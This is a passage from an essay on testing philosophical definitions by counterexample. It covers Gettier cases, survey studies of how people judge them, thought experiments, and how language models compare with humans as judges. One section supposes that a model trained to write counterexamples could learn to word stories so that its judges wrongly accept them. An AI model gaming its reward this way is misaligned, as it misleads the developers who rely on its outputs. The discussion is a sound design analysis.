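### Verdicts in the wording

Authors can also steer readers towards a verdict by how they tell the story. Malmgren notes that the standard description of a case leaves open whether the character knows and whether the belief is justified, since those are the questions the reader is meant to answer. Gettier's own text doesn't leave these questions open.

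Turri (2017), in *Experimental Epistemology and “Gettier” Cases*, discusses Gettier's second case, in which Smith concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Smith is right only because Brown happens to be there. Gettier writes that Smith picked the city "quite at random", "has no idea" where Brown is, and is right "by the sheerest coincidence". Gettier also tells readers outright that Smith is "completely justified" in his conclusion but does not know it is true.

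Turri concludes that Gettier's cases are useless for finding out how people judge knowledge. Experimenters now study those judgments with plainer stories. He finds similar faults in later cases. One states that its main character "is Gettiered". In another, an "honest and reliable" friend lies about owning a Ford, and the author never explains why.

Some of the phrases Turri objects to are there for a good reason. If Gettier had not said that Smith has no idea where Brown is, a reader might imagine that Brown had sent a postcard from Barcelona, in which case Smith would know. The remark about coincidence rules out a hidden connection between Smith's choice of city and Brown's travels. Gettier also used his two opening assumptions to argue that Smith is justified. But by writing that Smith does not know, he answered the question the reader was supposed to answer. Anyone checking a counterexample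 can delete sentences like that one, replace "the sheerest coincidence" with a less emphatic phrase, and see whether the verdict still seems right.

### Checking a counterexample step by step

Suppose someone defines lying as saying something you know is false. A critic describes Nora, an actress who says "It is Sunday morning" in a play on a Tuesday evening. The critic judges that Nora is not lying and concludes that the definition is too broad.

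| What has to hold | In this case | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The case is possible | Actors say false things on stage all the time | A program can look for contradictions in a formal version of the story. A person has to judge whether it could really happen, which is easy here. |
| What Nora says is false | Tuesday evening is not Sunday morning | A program, once someone has translated the story into formulas |
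| Nora knows that it is false | The text does not mention this, but readers assume she knows what day it is | Judgement about what is true in the story |
| Nora "says" it in the definition's sense | This depends on whether speaking a line in a play counts | Judgement about meaning |
| Nora is not lying | Nearly everyone would probably agree | Judgement about the concept |
| The definition is therefore false | If the other steps hold, Nora meets the conditions for lying but does not lie | A program |

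Whether the counterexample succeeds depends on what "says" means in the definition. If the author meant "asserts", the definition doesn't cover Nora's line, and the critic's refutation is mistaken. If the author meant "utters", the counterexample succeeds, and replacing "says" with "asserts" would be the natural repair. The verdict could also be wrong because "she" is ambiguous. The doctor in the play may well be lying to a patient, and a reader who answers that she is lying may mean the doctor.

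The case also has deviant versions. Nora might have promised a jet-lagged friend in the front row that she would tell him the real day and time from the stage. In that version, she arguably lies to him. The text allows this, but no ordinary reader would imagine it, so a judge should disregard it.

Computers are very good at the last step in the table, even when the argument involves "possibly" and "necessarily". *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) reports that a theorem prover called LEO-II found an inconsistency that nobody had noticed in Gödel's argument for the existence of God, which uses both notions. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) has since put the logic behind such arguments into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Programs can also show that an argument fails by finding a countermodel,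 a formal situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A program called Nitpick found the countermodels for *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), which is also about Gödel's argument.

A program could easily check the argument about Nora, which is much simpler than Gödel's. But the program would also approve a valid argument with a false verdict in it. Developers could ask a language model to supply the verdicts, but when Drucker and Mahowald used one as a judge, it accepted about twice as many counterexamples as human experts did.

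## How far people agree about philosophical cases

Philosophers have usually relied on their own verdicts about cases and assumed that other people would share them. Since about 2001, experimental philosophers have tested that assumption by asking large numbers of people about the cases. They have found wide agreement on some cases and nearly even splits on others.

### A cultural difference that did not hold up

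In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that people in other cultures might not share Gettier's verdict that the person in the story does not know. As Machery, Stich and colleagues summarise the result in *Gettier Was Framed!* (2018), participants with Western backgrounds agreed with philosophers, but most of those with East Asian and South Asian backgrounds thought that the person did know. If verdicts depend on where people grew up, philosophers need a reason to trust their own.

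The study was small and had no control stories, and other researchers could not reproduce the difference. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the test in 2015 with 140 people and reported no cross-cultural difference. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2021), written with Edouard Machery, Stich now accepts that several results from the 2001 paper failed to replicate.

Machery, Stich and colleagues then compared people in the United States, Japan, Brazil and India. They started with 520 participants and kept the 350 who understood the stories and thought the beliefs in them justified. Everyone read two Gettier cases:

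- **Hospital.** Paul's wife Mary is late home, so he telephones hospitals. One confirms that it has admitted a Mary Jones, and he rushes out to drive there. That patient is a stranger with the same name, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital.
- **Clock.** Wanda reads 4:15 from a station clock that stopped two days ago. By coincidence it is 4:15.

After each story, participants said whether the person knows or doesn't know. Later they answered a sharper question, whether she knows or only "feels like" she knows without actually knowing. The table gives the percentage who denied knowledge.

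| Country | Participants | Hospital, plain | Hospital, sharper | Clock, plain | Clock, sharper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 92 | 73 | 86 | 38 | 54 |
| Japan | 142 | 78 | 89 | 33 | 47 |
| Brazil | 47 | 85 | 96 | 36 | 57 |
| India | 69 | 36 | 88 | 28 | 57 |

Indian participants answered the plain question about the hospital very differently from participants elsewhere, but they answered the sharper question similarly. At least half of them must have switched answers within a few minutes. Machery and colleagues suspect the cause is the Bengali verb *jáná*, the usual translation of "know", which does not always distinguish knowing from believing. Someone who saw only the answers to the plain question could easily mistake a difference in meaning between "know" and *jáná* for a disagreement about knowledge.

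### Two stories with the same structure

In every country in the table, people denied knowledge much less often in the clock story than in the hospital story. The order of the stories may have contributed to this difference, because everyone read the clock story last, straight after one about Emma, who justifiably but wrongly believes that a fake diamond is real. Machery and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 298 Americans, each of whom read Emma's story and only one of the Gettier cases, in random order.

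The difference between the stories remained. On the plain question, 76% denied that Paul knew and 35% denied that Wanda did. On the sharper question, the figures were 85% and 63%. A third experiment, with 303 people, found a similar gap on the plain question (74% against 43%) and a smaller one on the sharper question. Psychologists call this a framing effect, in which details that should be irrelevant change people's judgements.

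The order of the stories mattered less. On the plain question, 62% of participants denied knowledge when they read the Gettier case first, compared with 50% when they had just read about Emma's fake diamond. Reading a story about ordinary knowledge first had no such effect. Machery and colleagues suggest that Emma's mistake draws attention to truth, which makes a belief that happens to be true look more like knowledge. The order effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041 on the plain question and 0.046 on the sharper one), so it is much less secure than the difference between the stories.

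Machery and colleagues conclude that we should suspend judgement about whether people in Gettier cases have knowledge. They argue that both stories describe a justified belief that is true by luck, and that nobody can say which of the two reactions is mistaken. They also consider the objection that people who read Emma's story first might have learned something from it, which would make it reasonable for them to change their verdict. They reply that it is unclear what the story could have taught those readers.

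Their conclusion seems too strong. As they mention, Paul has a conspicuous false belief about which hospital his wife is in, and participants may have been thinking of that when they denied that he knew. Some of those who said that Wanda knows the time may have meant only that she thinks she knows it, and the sharper question was designed to detect this. When Americans answered that question in the second and third experiments, most gave Gettier's verdict on both stories. In the four-country study, however, only 52% gave it about the clock story, so the majority is not reliable.

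### Squirrels, buildings and diamonds

Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study about people who pick out a real thing among convincing fakes. The study, *Registered Replication Report*, was designed to repeat a 2015 experiment by John Turri and colleagues. The journal accepted the new study's plan before data collection began, which stops researchers from choosing an analysis to suit the results.

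In Turri's story, an ecologist called Darrel correctly identifies a squirrel's species, unaware that all the other animals around it belong to a different, almost identical species. Participants credited him with knowledge about as often as when the story mentioned no lookalikes. But only 98 people took part in that comparison, too few to detect a modest difference.

Hall and colleagues added two stories of the same kind. In one, Gerald correctly identifies a real building in an area full of fakes. In the other, Emma this time happens to pick a real diamond among imitations. Each story had three versions: one with ordinary knowledge, one with a belief that is true by luck, and one in which the person picks a fake and so believes something false. Every participant read all three stories, each in a different version.

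Student teams at 37 sites in 19 countries and territories collected the data between January 2019 and June 2021. Of the 9,440 people who completed the survey, Hall and colleagues kept 4,826. Most of the others had failed a question about what happened in one of the stories. The participants' average age was 25, about 70% were women, and a third lived in the United States. The sample included nobody from Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and only 141 people from Taiwan and Singapore. The study is therefore a poor test of Weinberg, Nichols and Stich's claim, though it is a good way to check whether the result holds across Europe and the English-speaking countries.

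Most participants answered on a scale from 0 ("believes") to 100 ("knows"). Fewer than 3% of these answers fell between 41 and 59, so Hall and colleagues dropped those and treated the rest as yes or no. Participants also judged whether the belief was reasonable, and 93% of the time they said it was. The table gives the percentage of participants who said that the person knew. The last column compares the first two versions using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

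| Story | Ordinary knowledge | True by luck | False belief | Effect of luck (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel's squirrel | 71 | 60 | 23 | 0.12 |
| Gerald's building | 63 | 50 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Emma's diamond | 35 | 18 | 10 | 0.19 |
| All three | 57 | 43 | 18 | – |

In every story, luck made people less willing to say "knows", and the results barely differed from one site to another. Overall, the odds that a participant credited someone with knowledge were 1.86 times as high in the ordinary version as in the lucky one. Turri's much smaller experiment had produced a similar ratio, 2.00, but with a margin of error from 0.77 to 5.21. The two studies are therefore compatible, and Turri's probably had too few participants to detect the effect.

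The effect is small, though. Luck lowered the share who said "knows" by 11 to 17 percentage points, whereas the lucky versions of Darrel's and Emma's stories differ from each other by 42 points. Even in the ordinary versions, 43% of participants denied that the person knew. And 18% said that someone knew something false, although these participants had correctly answered a question about what was true in the story.

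Hall and colleagues offer several explanations for the differences between the stories. One is that Darrel is an expert, whereas every version of Emma's story mentions that she cannot tell a diamond from an imitation. Some of their collaborators tested the effect of expertise with a separate story and found that people were more likely to credit an expert with knowledge than a novice. Participants may also have found it easier to think of ways for a shopper to check a diamond than for an ecologist to check a squirrel. The main study did not vary these features independently, so it cannot show how much each one contributes.

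Other experiments by Turri and his colleagues produced even higher rates. In one, 83% of participants said that a shopper knew her diamond was real although something had nearly made her belief false, compared with 90% when there was no such threat. Turri has estimated that the share of people who say the character knows ranges from under 20% to over 80% across Gettier cases, though Hall and colleagues say it is unclear where those figures come from. Philosophers class all these stories as Gettier cases, but most people evidently do not treat them alike, so we can predict little about how they will judge the ecologist from their agreement about the man with ten coins in his pocket.

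### Whether groups disagree

In 2019 the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe argued that philosophical verdicts are surprisingly similar across cultures, ages and other groups, citing 30 studies with 12,696 participants in total. Stich and Machery accused him of cherry-picking and listed 100 studies that report differences, on subjects including morality, free will and knowledge. These studies had more than 40 million participants in total, but all except about 93,000 were in just three of them. Stich and Machery add that the famous failures to replicate all concern just two papers, and that nobody had published an attempt to repeat the cross-cultural and developmental studies that support Knobe.

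The two lists conflict less than they seem to. Stich and Machery include a study if it reports any difference between groups, however small, and they count personality and thinking style as group differences. Their list even includes Kim and Yuan's paper, because of a footnote, and a study of 8,778 people whose title begins *Intuitive Moral Judgments Are Robust*. Knobe, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, replies that he never denied such differences. He claims that odd patterns first seen in one group keep turning up in others, and he finds them in several of the studies that Stich and Machery cite against him.

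One of these concerns what people do intentionally. Americans tend to say that a boss who knowingly causes a side effect, without caring about it, causes it intentionally if it is harmful but not if it is helpful. Children show the same pattern from about the age of four, as soon as they can understand that someone might not care. Robbins and colleagues tested it in several cultures and found the reverse in some of them. But in the Pacific islands, their story was about a high chief instead of a company boss. When they replaced the chief with a commoner, people in Samoa and Vanuatu became far less inclined to call the helpful effect intentional. Stich and Machery can fairly list this as a cultural difference, though it is equally fair for Knobe to say that the difference is about chiefs rather than intention.

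The other example is free will. In one study, researchers asked more than 5,000 people on four continents whether anyone could have free will in a deterministic universe, where earlier events fix everything that happens. They reported that Asian participants distinguished less sharply than others between this question and a second puzzle about responsibility. Knobe reanalysed the answers to the free will question alone and found almost the same split in every region. Overall, 47% said free will was possible and 53% said it was not.

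The stability of that split is not evidence that people judge the matter well. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021), Knobe points out that about half of the participants got it wrong, whichever answer is correct. He thinks many people feel pulled both ways by processes in their minds, and that this conflict may be much the same everywhere.

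Knobe seems to be right that the early picture of deep cultural divisions was mistaken, at least for Gettier cases. Stich and Machery are right that smaller differences are common, but neither side's list of studies shows how large a typical difference is. Anyone who plans to use verdicts as data needs to know how large the differences are for each case, and counting the studies on either side doesn't show this.

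### Reflection and philosophical training

Defenders of philosophical method sometimes reply that survey participants' quick answers are weak evidence, because philosophers think hard about their cases. There is some evidence that more reflective people make judgments closer to those of philosophers. The cognitive reflection test measures how well people resist a tempting first answer and work out a better one. According to Knobe, high scorers are more likely to give Gettier's verdict. They are also more likely to say that determinism rules out free will, a correlation that also appears among Asian participants.

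These are comparisons between different people, so they do not show that anyone's verdict changes on reflection. High scorers might simply read more carefully. To settle this, researchers would have to ask the same people for a verdict before and after thinking about a case. Machery's two questions come close to this. Across the four countries, 34% denied that Wanda knew in answer to the plain question and 52% in answer to the sharper one. But the wording of the sharper question also gave people a reason to deny it, so we cannot tell how much of the change came from thinking harder.

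The gap between philosophers and everyone else is better documented. Stich and Machery describe two studies by the psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman. The first gave a Gettier case to 950 professors, including 75 philosophers, at 11 American and Canadian universities, and to 224 people without advanced degrees. The second gave 835 academics and 112 laypeople a case that raises a sceptical doubt about what someone knows. In both studies, the philosophers' verdicts differed greatly from those of the laypeople and the other academics.

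Philosophers are also outliers on whether knowledge depends on what is at stake. Many have held that people are less willing to say that someone knows something when a mistake would have serious consequences. A survey of 3,530 people in 19 countries found virtually no sign of this. Knobe fully concedes that philosophers are outliers and says he had overlooked this.

This leaves open whether training makes philosophers' verdicts better or only different. Philosophers may notice features of a case that others miss. Starmans and Friedman suggest that studying philosophy may instead create an "echo chamber" cut off from how other people use the concept. Students who never shared Gettier's verdict may also have been less likely to become philosophers. A physicist who disagrees with the public about how objects fall can drop one and show them, but philosophers have no independent way to check who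 is right about Wanda. Training does not guarantee agreement either, since Drucker and Mahowald's philosophically trained raters often disagreed about counterexamples written by a language model.

### What disagreement would do to a training signal

If developers reward a model for a counterexample when human judges agree with its verdict, disagreement between individuals makes the reward noisy. Among Hall's participants, 90% denied that Emma knew her diamond was real when it was a fake, so a majority of three judges chosen at random would agree with them about 97% of the time. In the lucky version of Darrel's story, 60% said that he knew, and even a majority of nine judges would agree with them only about 73% of the time. Participants split almost exactly in half over Gerald's lucky story, so adding judges would not help. Developers could measure the split first and leave such cases out,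 but they might then lose many of the cases that philosophers find most interesting.

Disagreement between groups is harder to notice, because judges within one group may agree with each other. A panel of philosophers and a panel of laypeople could reward opposite verdicts on the same case, and adding judges to either panel would not reveal the disagreement. The model would learn the concept of whichever group the developers had hired, so they would have to decide whose concept they wanted, or at least test a sample of cases with both groups.

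The effects of wording are the most dangerous, because the model writes the stories and can learn which details sway its judges. In the version of Emma's story that Hall and colleagues intended as ordinary knowledge, she buys a real diamond in an ordinary shop. Her belief that it is a diamond is true, and 94% of participants thought it reasonable, but 65% denied that she knew. If the majority verdict were accepted, this case would refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Perhaps these participants were right that someone who can't recognise a diamond doesn't know that she has one. But if they were only reacting to an unflattering description of Emma, a model could produce false refutations by making its characters look incompetent.

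Matched stories like Hall's offer some protection. Judges could assess each counterexample alongside a version without the feature that supposedly prevents knowledge, and the model would earn a reward only if most of them said "doesn't know" about the counterexample and "knows" about the other version. Under that rule, none of Hall's three stories would earn a reward. Most people thought that Darrel knew in both versions and that Emma knew in neither, and Gerald's story missed the threshold by a fraction of a percentage point. If the reward depended instead on how much the share of "knows" answers dropped between versions, all three would earn a small reward.

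## Whether far-fetched cases count as evidence

Anyone could read the right time off a stopped clock, as Wanda did. Philosophers also test definitions with cases that have never happened, such as brain transplants, people who split in two, and exact duplicates.

Suppose someone defines personal identity by saying that a later person is the same person as an earlier one if and only if she has the earlier one's memories and character. Ana lies down in a hospital scanner, which malfunctions and assembles a second woman in the next room. The second woman matches Ana in every detail and also remembers lying down. Both women now have Ana's memories and character, so the definition implies that each of them is Ana. But if both are Ana, they are the same woman, and there are plainly two women, since one can fall asleep while the other stays awake. So the definition is too broad, at least if the story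 is possible.

### The argument for counting them

Definitions of this kind are claims about what is necessarily true, as Machery explains in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). A single possible exception therefore refutes them, however unlikely.

Strange cases can also separate features that always occur together in life. People normally keep the same body and the same memories, so a definition of personal identity based on the body and one based on memory agree about nearly everyone. To choose between them, philosophers need a case in which someone's memories are separated from her body. *Reconsidering a transplant* (Beck 2016) discusses one in which surgeons move someone's cerebrum, and her memories with it, into another body. If we judge that she now has a new body, then keeping the same body is not necessary for being the same person.

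A strange case can be easy to judge. Stoner and Swartwood (2017), in *Fanciful Examples*, imagine a huge seven-legged alien with a snout that lands on Earth and asks the way to the library because it wants to understand the television series *Ally McBeal*. Almost nobody would think it permissible to kill and eat the alien to see how it tastes, so being human is not what makes a creature matter morally.

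Extreme cases can even correct our judgement of ordinary ones. *In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood 2025) illustrates this with a game-show puzzle in which a prize is behind one of three doors. You pick a door, the host opens another that is empty, and you may switch to the one that remains. Most people think switching makes no difference. If there are a hundred doors and the host opens ninety-eight empty ones, you should obviously switch, and the same reasoning applies to three. But we can confirm this answer by calculating the odds or playing the game many times, and we can't check a verdict about Ana in either way.

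### Disturbing characteristics

Machery thinks that people are usually good at telling knowledge from ignorance and right from wrong, and that they can judge written stories and merely possible situations well enough. He therefore needs to explain why their verdicts on philosophical cases should be any worse. His answer is that these cases tend to have "disturbing" characteristics, which interfere with normally reliable judgement:

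- **Unusualness.** The case describes a kind of situation that people rarely have to judge.
- **Atypicality.** The case pulls apart features that normally go together. If people recognise knowledge by a familiar package of features, they may go wrong when part of the package is missing.
- **Entanglement.** Irrelevant details of the story influence the verdict, as an unflattering description of a shopper might.

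Philosophers use atypical cases because they separate features that usually go together, but Machery thinks the same separation makes verdicts about them unreliable, like readings from a thermometer at temperatures for which nobody has calibrated it. He argues that most of the cases experimenters have tested produce unreliable verdicts, and that most other philosophical cases plausibly do too. He concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about any case not known to be an exception. Thinking harder may not help, since *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) found that prompting people to reflect left their verdicts unchanged.

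In *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, Cappelen objects that unusual cases are often easy to judge. Nobody has seen an orange elephant, but if one orange elephant is in a room and seven more walk in, there are eight. Machery had replied to an earlier version that an elephant's colour is irrelevant to the judgement, but in this version the question is about orange elephants. The example shows that a case can have strange contents and still be easy to judge. It is weaker evidence against the idea that an unfamiliar *kind* of judgement is unreliable, because we count things every day but never have to decide which of two identical women is Ana.

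Stoner and Swartwood would judge each case separately. They ask whether readers reach a clear verdict, whether readers stand by it after reflection, and whether the verdict conflicts with the claim under attack. Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays arguably fails the second test. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He seems irrational at first, but it is very hard to imagine having his preferences, so we should not trust that reaction much. Real cases can also be hard to imagine. Stoner and Swartwood point out that most Americans today would find it difficult to imagine the outlook of someone born into slavery.

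### Taking a Gettier case apart

Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, accept that ordinary judgement is generally reliable and use this to defend Gettier's verdict against Machery. They divide the hospital story into two parts:

1. A hospital tells Paul that it has admitted a Mary Jones, but the patient is a stranger. He reasonably believes that his wife is in hospital, though the call has taught him nothing about her.
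2. Paul's wife is in a different hospital, so anyone who believes that she is in hospital is right.

We make judgements like these all the time. Suppose Ann asks Bob whether Carol eats meat. Bob, thinking of a different Carol, says that she is vegetarian. Ann has learned nothing about the Carol she asked about, and we can tell this without knowing what that Carol eats. Similarly, we don't need to hear where Paul's wife is to judge that he doesn't know. Combining the two parts adds a coincidence, but coincidences happen in ordinary life without making our judgements unreliable.

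Hawke and Schoonen also deny that separating features that usually go together always makes verdicts unreliable. For example, people often have good reasons to believe something false, and we confidently say that they don't know it. On entanglement, they grant that irrelevant details may influence verdicts on some Gettier cases. But if verdicts on all of them were unreliable, it would be surprising for so many people in different countries to agree about Paul.

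This is a good defence of the hospital story. It should also work for the clock, since nobody learns the time from a clock that stopped two days ago, whatever the time is. Yet people are less willing to deny that Wanda knows. Perhaps they would agree more if they judged the two parts separately, which researchers could easily test.

Machery compares philosophical cases to a brand of eggs. If some have salmonella, we should stop eating that brand even if we don't know which others are contaminated. Hawke and Schoonen prefer the example of the Netherlands in 2017, where the insecticide fipronil got into many eggs. Dutch eggs carry serial numbers, so the authorities published a list of the suspect ones and people could keep eating the rest. Philosophers can likewise tell many exotic cases from mundane ones, though Hawke and Schoonen admit that entanglement is harder to spot.

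They do not extend their defence to exotic cases. They tentatively keep a narrower version of Machery's argument, in which philosophers should suspend judgement about exotic cases but need them to establish ambitious claims about what is necessary. If there is no other way to establish those claims, we cannot answer many philosophical questions. Gettier's refutation would still stand, because one mundane case is enough to refute a definition, but philosophers could not show that any replacement definition held in every possible case.

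### Missing details and hidden impossibilities

In 1988 the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes objected to thought experiments about personal identity. According to *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017), she thought they should meet the standards of a real experiment, in which the experimenter changes one thing and keeps everything else fixed. A story about people who split in two does not meet those standards. In a passage that Beck quotes, Wilkes asks how often they split, whether they can prevent it, and how marriage would work. Readers who answer these questions differently may reach different verdicts for reasons that have nothing to do with identity.

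Her other objection is that we can imagine impossible things. We can picture an iron bar floating on water, although iron is more than seven times as dense. Wilkes thinks human beings who split are impossible in a similar way. Our biology rules out such a story if it is set in our world. If it is set in a world with different biology, the characters are not human beings, and we no longer know what to say about them. She therefore recommends that philosophers use real scientific cases.

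The iron bar is a weak example because a law of physics stops it from floating, and a definition that claims to hold in every possible case has to hold under other laws too. Wilkes replies that biological facts depend on one another, so a world where people split would differ from ours in countless ways. But a definition of a person should cover any person, human or not.

Beck replies that the question is whether our concept applies to the people in the story, not what concept they would have. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* defends Wilkes on this point, arguing that she wanted the background fixed to isolate one variable, not to find out how imaginary people would talk. Beck is more successful in replying that a case needs very little detail if it only has to refute a definition, and that a single accident would not change the institution of marriage.

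He adds that the brief description must not hide a deep impossibility, which is hard to rule out. Boardman and Schoonen, in *Core Imagination*, argue that suitably constrained imagination gives us knowledge of everyday possibilities. Even if they are right, imagining Ana's duplicate may not tell us whether one could exist.

### Imaginary cases in ethics

Jonathan Dancy's *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985) questions whether we can apply verdicts on imaginary cases to real ones. Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, describes Dancy's example, in which a dishonest trustee sells a collector part of an orphan's estate for too low a price and keeps the money. The collector ought to give the property back when the orphan grows up, so perhaps Britain ought to return the Elgin Marbles to Greece.

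Dancy replies that an imaginary case is only a sketch, and that the real case may have some further feature that changes the verdict. If we knew that it had no such feature, we would know enough to judge the real case directly. The orphan's story can show only that certain features *may* matter in the dispute over the marbles.

An imaginary case can still refute a general principle, because a counterexample only has to show an exception. Dancy himself uses cases this way. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but he says it isn't if the book turns out to be stolen.

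His point does limit what we can conclude from a refutation. Stoner and Swartwood discuss James Rachels's story of two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath, while Jones, who came to do the same, watches his cousin slip and drown. They seem equally wicked, which refutes the principle that killing is always worse than letting someone die. Rachels wanted to conclude that killing is never worse in itself, but the difference between killing and letting die might still matter in other cases, such as euthanasia.

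A story in which only torture can stop a bomb may refute the principle that torture is wrong in every possible case. But it does not support a policy of torture in the real world, where interrogators rarely know they have the right suspect and torture does not produce reliable information.

### Whether a definition has to hold in every possible world

In *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?*, McGinn argues that it is. He accepts that Gettier cases are possible and are not knowledge, but he denies that a good theory of knowledge has to cover them. A philosopher who imagines water made of something else does not refute a chemist who says that water consists of H₂O, because the chemist is talking about water as it actually is. In the same way, the old definition of knowledge as true justified belief identifies the main elements of knowledge and distinguishes it from mere opinion.

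Many philosophers would object that if water is H₂O, it is H₂O in every possible world. McGinn replies that the chemist is saying what water consists of, and need not be claiming that water and H₂O are identical.

The comparison with the chemist doesn't quite fit. McGinn treats the stopped clock as an oddity that doesn't count against the theory, but clocks do stop, and someone has surely read the right time from one by luck. The chemist only has to limit her claim to the actual world, while McGinn has to limit his to typical cases of knowledge. It is then hard to say what would refute his claim, because its defenders can call any awkward case untypical. He himself notes that a bad theory, such as the theory that knowledge is "a very special kind of belief", may have no counterexamples. His modest claim may well be true, but it isn't the one Gettier refuted, so a judge needs to know whether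 a definition is meant to cover all cases or only typical ones.

### The clock, the duplicate and the limits of realistic cases

The objections apply very differently to Wanda's clock and Ana's duplicate.

| Objection | Stopped clock | Accidental duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The judgement is unfamiliar | Weak, since people often deal with misleading sources and coincidences | Strong if we ask which woman is Ana, weak if we ask how many women there are |
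| Irrelevant details influence the verdict | A real risk, as the surveys suggest | A real risk, for example if the story calls one woman "the copy" |
| The story leaves out too much | Weak, though Wanda might have other evidence of the time | Moderate, since it may matter how the machine works |
| The case may be impossible | No force, since it could happen today | Strong |
| A good theory need not cover the case | Applies only if the theory is limited to typical cases | Applies even if the theory covers everything that actually happens |

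Doubts about our verdicts weaken the duplicate example less than one might expect. The refutation requires only that there was one woman before the accident and two after it, so it doesn't matter which woman is Ana. Even this requirement can be disputed, because on David Lewis's theory of identity, two people could share a body until the accident separates them. But the more serious doubt is whether the accident is possible at all.

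Someone using a language model to search for counterexamples could limit it to realistic cases. These would certainly be possible, and judges would be more likely to give reliable verdicts on them. But banning strange contents would be a crude way to do this, since it would exclude the alien case, which is easy to judge, and keep the Wanda case, which people disagree about. It would be better to ask, as Hawke and Schoonen do, whether a case divides into parts that people already know how to judge. Realistic stories also tend to contain more detail. Furman notes in *What Use Are Real-World Cases for Philosophers?* that removing detail helps philosophers concentrate on the principle they are testing, but may also remove something relevant.

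The main drawback of considering only realistic cases is that some mistaken definitions would go unrefuted. Severe amnesia can destroy many of a person's memories and leave her body intact, so real cases can help test whether memory is necessary for being the same person. But nobody has ever kept her memories and moved to a new body. If it is a mistake to define personal identity by the body, a search limited to realistic cases might never find the counterexample.

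## How language models judge philosophical cases compared with people

Developers who train a model to write counterexamples would need verdicts on thousands of new cases, too many to put to a panel of people. They could ask another language model instead. Researchers have given models the stories and questions used in published experiments with people, and the results give some idea of how well this would work.

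### Eight experiments repeated in 2023

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. They told each model that it was an AI that reacts to short stories on psychological scales, and asked it to answer with only a number. They collected 100 responses per model for each study (200 for a study of consent), but some models often gave unusable answers. For most studies, they averaged the answers to each version of each story and calculated how strongly each model's averages correlated with people's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

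GPT-4's judgements were the closest to people's overall, but the correlation varied widely by subject. It was 0.96 for judgements about when deception is permissible, 0.68 for causation and 0.58 for consent.

In one of the causation stories, Billy and Suzy both arrive at an office at nine, although their boss has forbidden Billy to come in. A motion detector goes off because more than one person is in the room. People are more inclined to say that Billy caused this if he was breaking a rule. In a second version, one person is enough to set off the detector, and people are *less* inclined to say that Billy caused it if he was breaking a rule. The experiment was designed to reveal this reversal. In both versions, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro were more inclined to say that Billy was the cause if he was breaking a rule. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 reversed direction as people do, although the reversals were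 small enough to be chance. Claude still had the lowest correlation with people in this study, at −0.01, and the model with the highest correlation did not show the reversal.

### What lower variance hides

The eight studies included Knobe's story of the uncaring boss. In Knobe's experiment, 82% of people said that a chairman who harmed the environment did so intentionally, but only 23% said this of one who helped it. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 answered "intentional" every time for the harm and "not intentional" every time for the help. They matched the majority on both versions, but a developer could not learn from their answers that about a fifth of people disagree on each version.

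The models' answers also varied less than people's in most of the other studies. Psychologists call the extreme form of this uniformity the "correct answer" effect, because a model answers a disputed question as uniformly as people would answer an arithmetic problem. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) warns that such low variance can hide differences between experimental conditions and distort estimates of their size.

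A high correlation between a model's answers and people's doesn't show that the model reproduces people's disagreement. Suppose that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of people answer "knows" in four cases, and that the figures for the model's answers are 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%. The correlation is 0.89, even though people are split fairly evenly on the second and third cases and the model's answers to each don't vary.

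Running one model repeatedly measures how consistent the model is, not how far people agree. The difference matters for cases that divide people, such as the lucky version of Darrel's squirrel story. If a model gave the majority verdict, "knows", on every run, a developer might mistake the case for a clear one.

### Newer models

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, on 12 classic studies. It matched the number of model runs to the original number of participants, which ranged from tens to over 2,100. Some prompts gave only the task, while others told the model to act as a participant, with or without a particular age, gender, occupation and life story.

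Their main score estimates how likely it is that the human data and the model data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. If h is the probability that the effect is real given people's answers, and m is the same probability given the model's, the basic formula is:

score = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

Liu and colleagues chose effects that are well established in people, so h is close to 1 and the score is close to m. The models averaged 0.40, and the best combination of model and prompt reached 0.53. The models tended to reproduce an effect closely or miss it almost entirely. They were even worse at matching the size of effects. The best score for this was 0.265, while an ideal repeat of the experiments with people would score about 0.93. Drawing each answer at random from one of the ten models made the match worse, although it might have been expected to restore some human variety.

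Most of these were the smaller, cheaper models in their families, so stronger ones might do better. The 12 studies also include economic games and estimation tasks that have little to do with philosophy. Knobe's study is one of four in social psychology, where the average was somewhat higher, at 0.46.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) studied only intentional action in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one, and asked each model 283 times to rate how intentional the effect was from 0 to 10. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

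| Who answered | Harmful effect | Helpful effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
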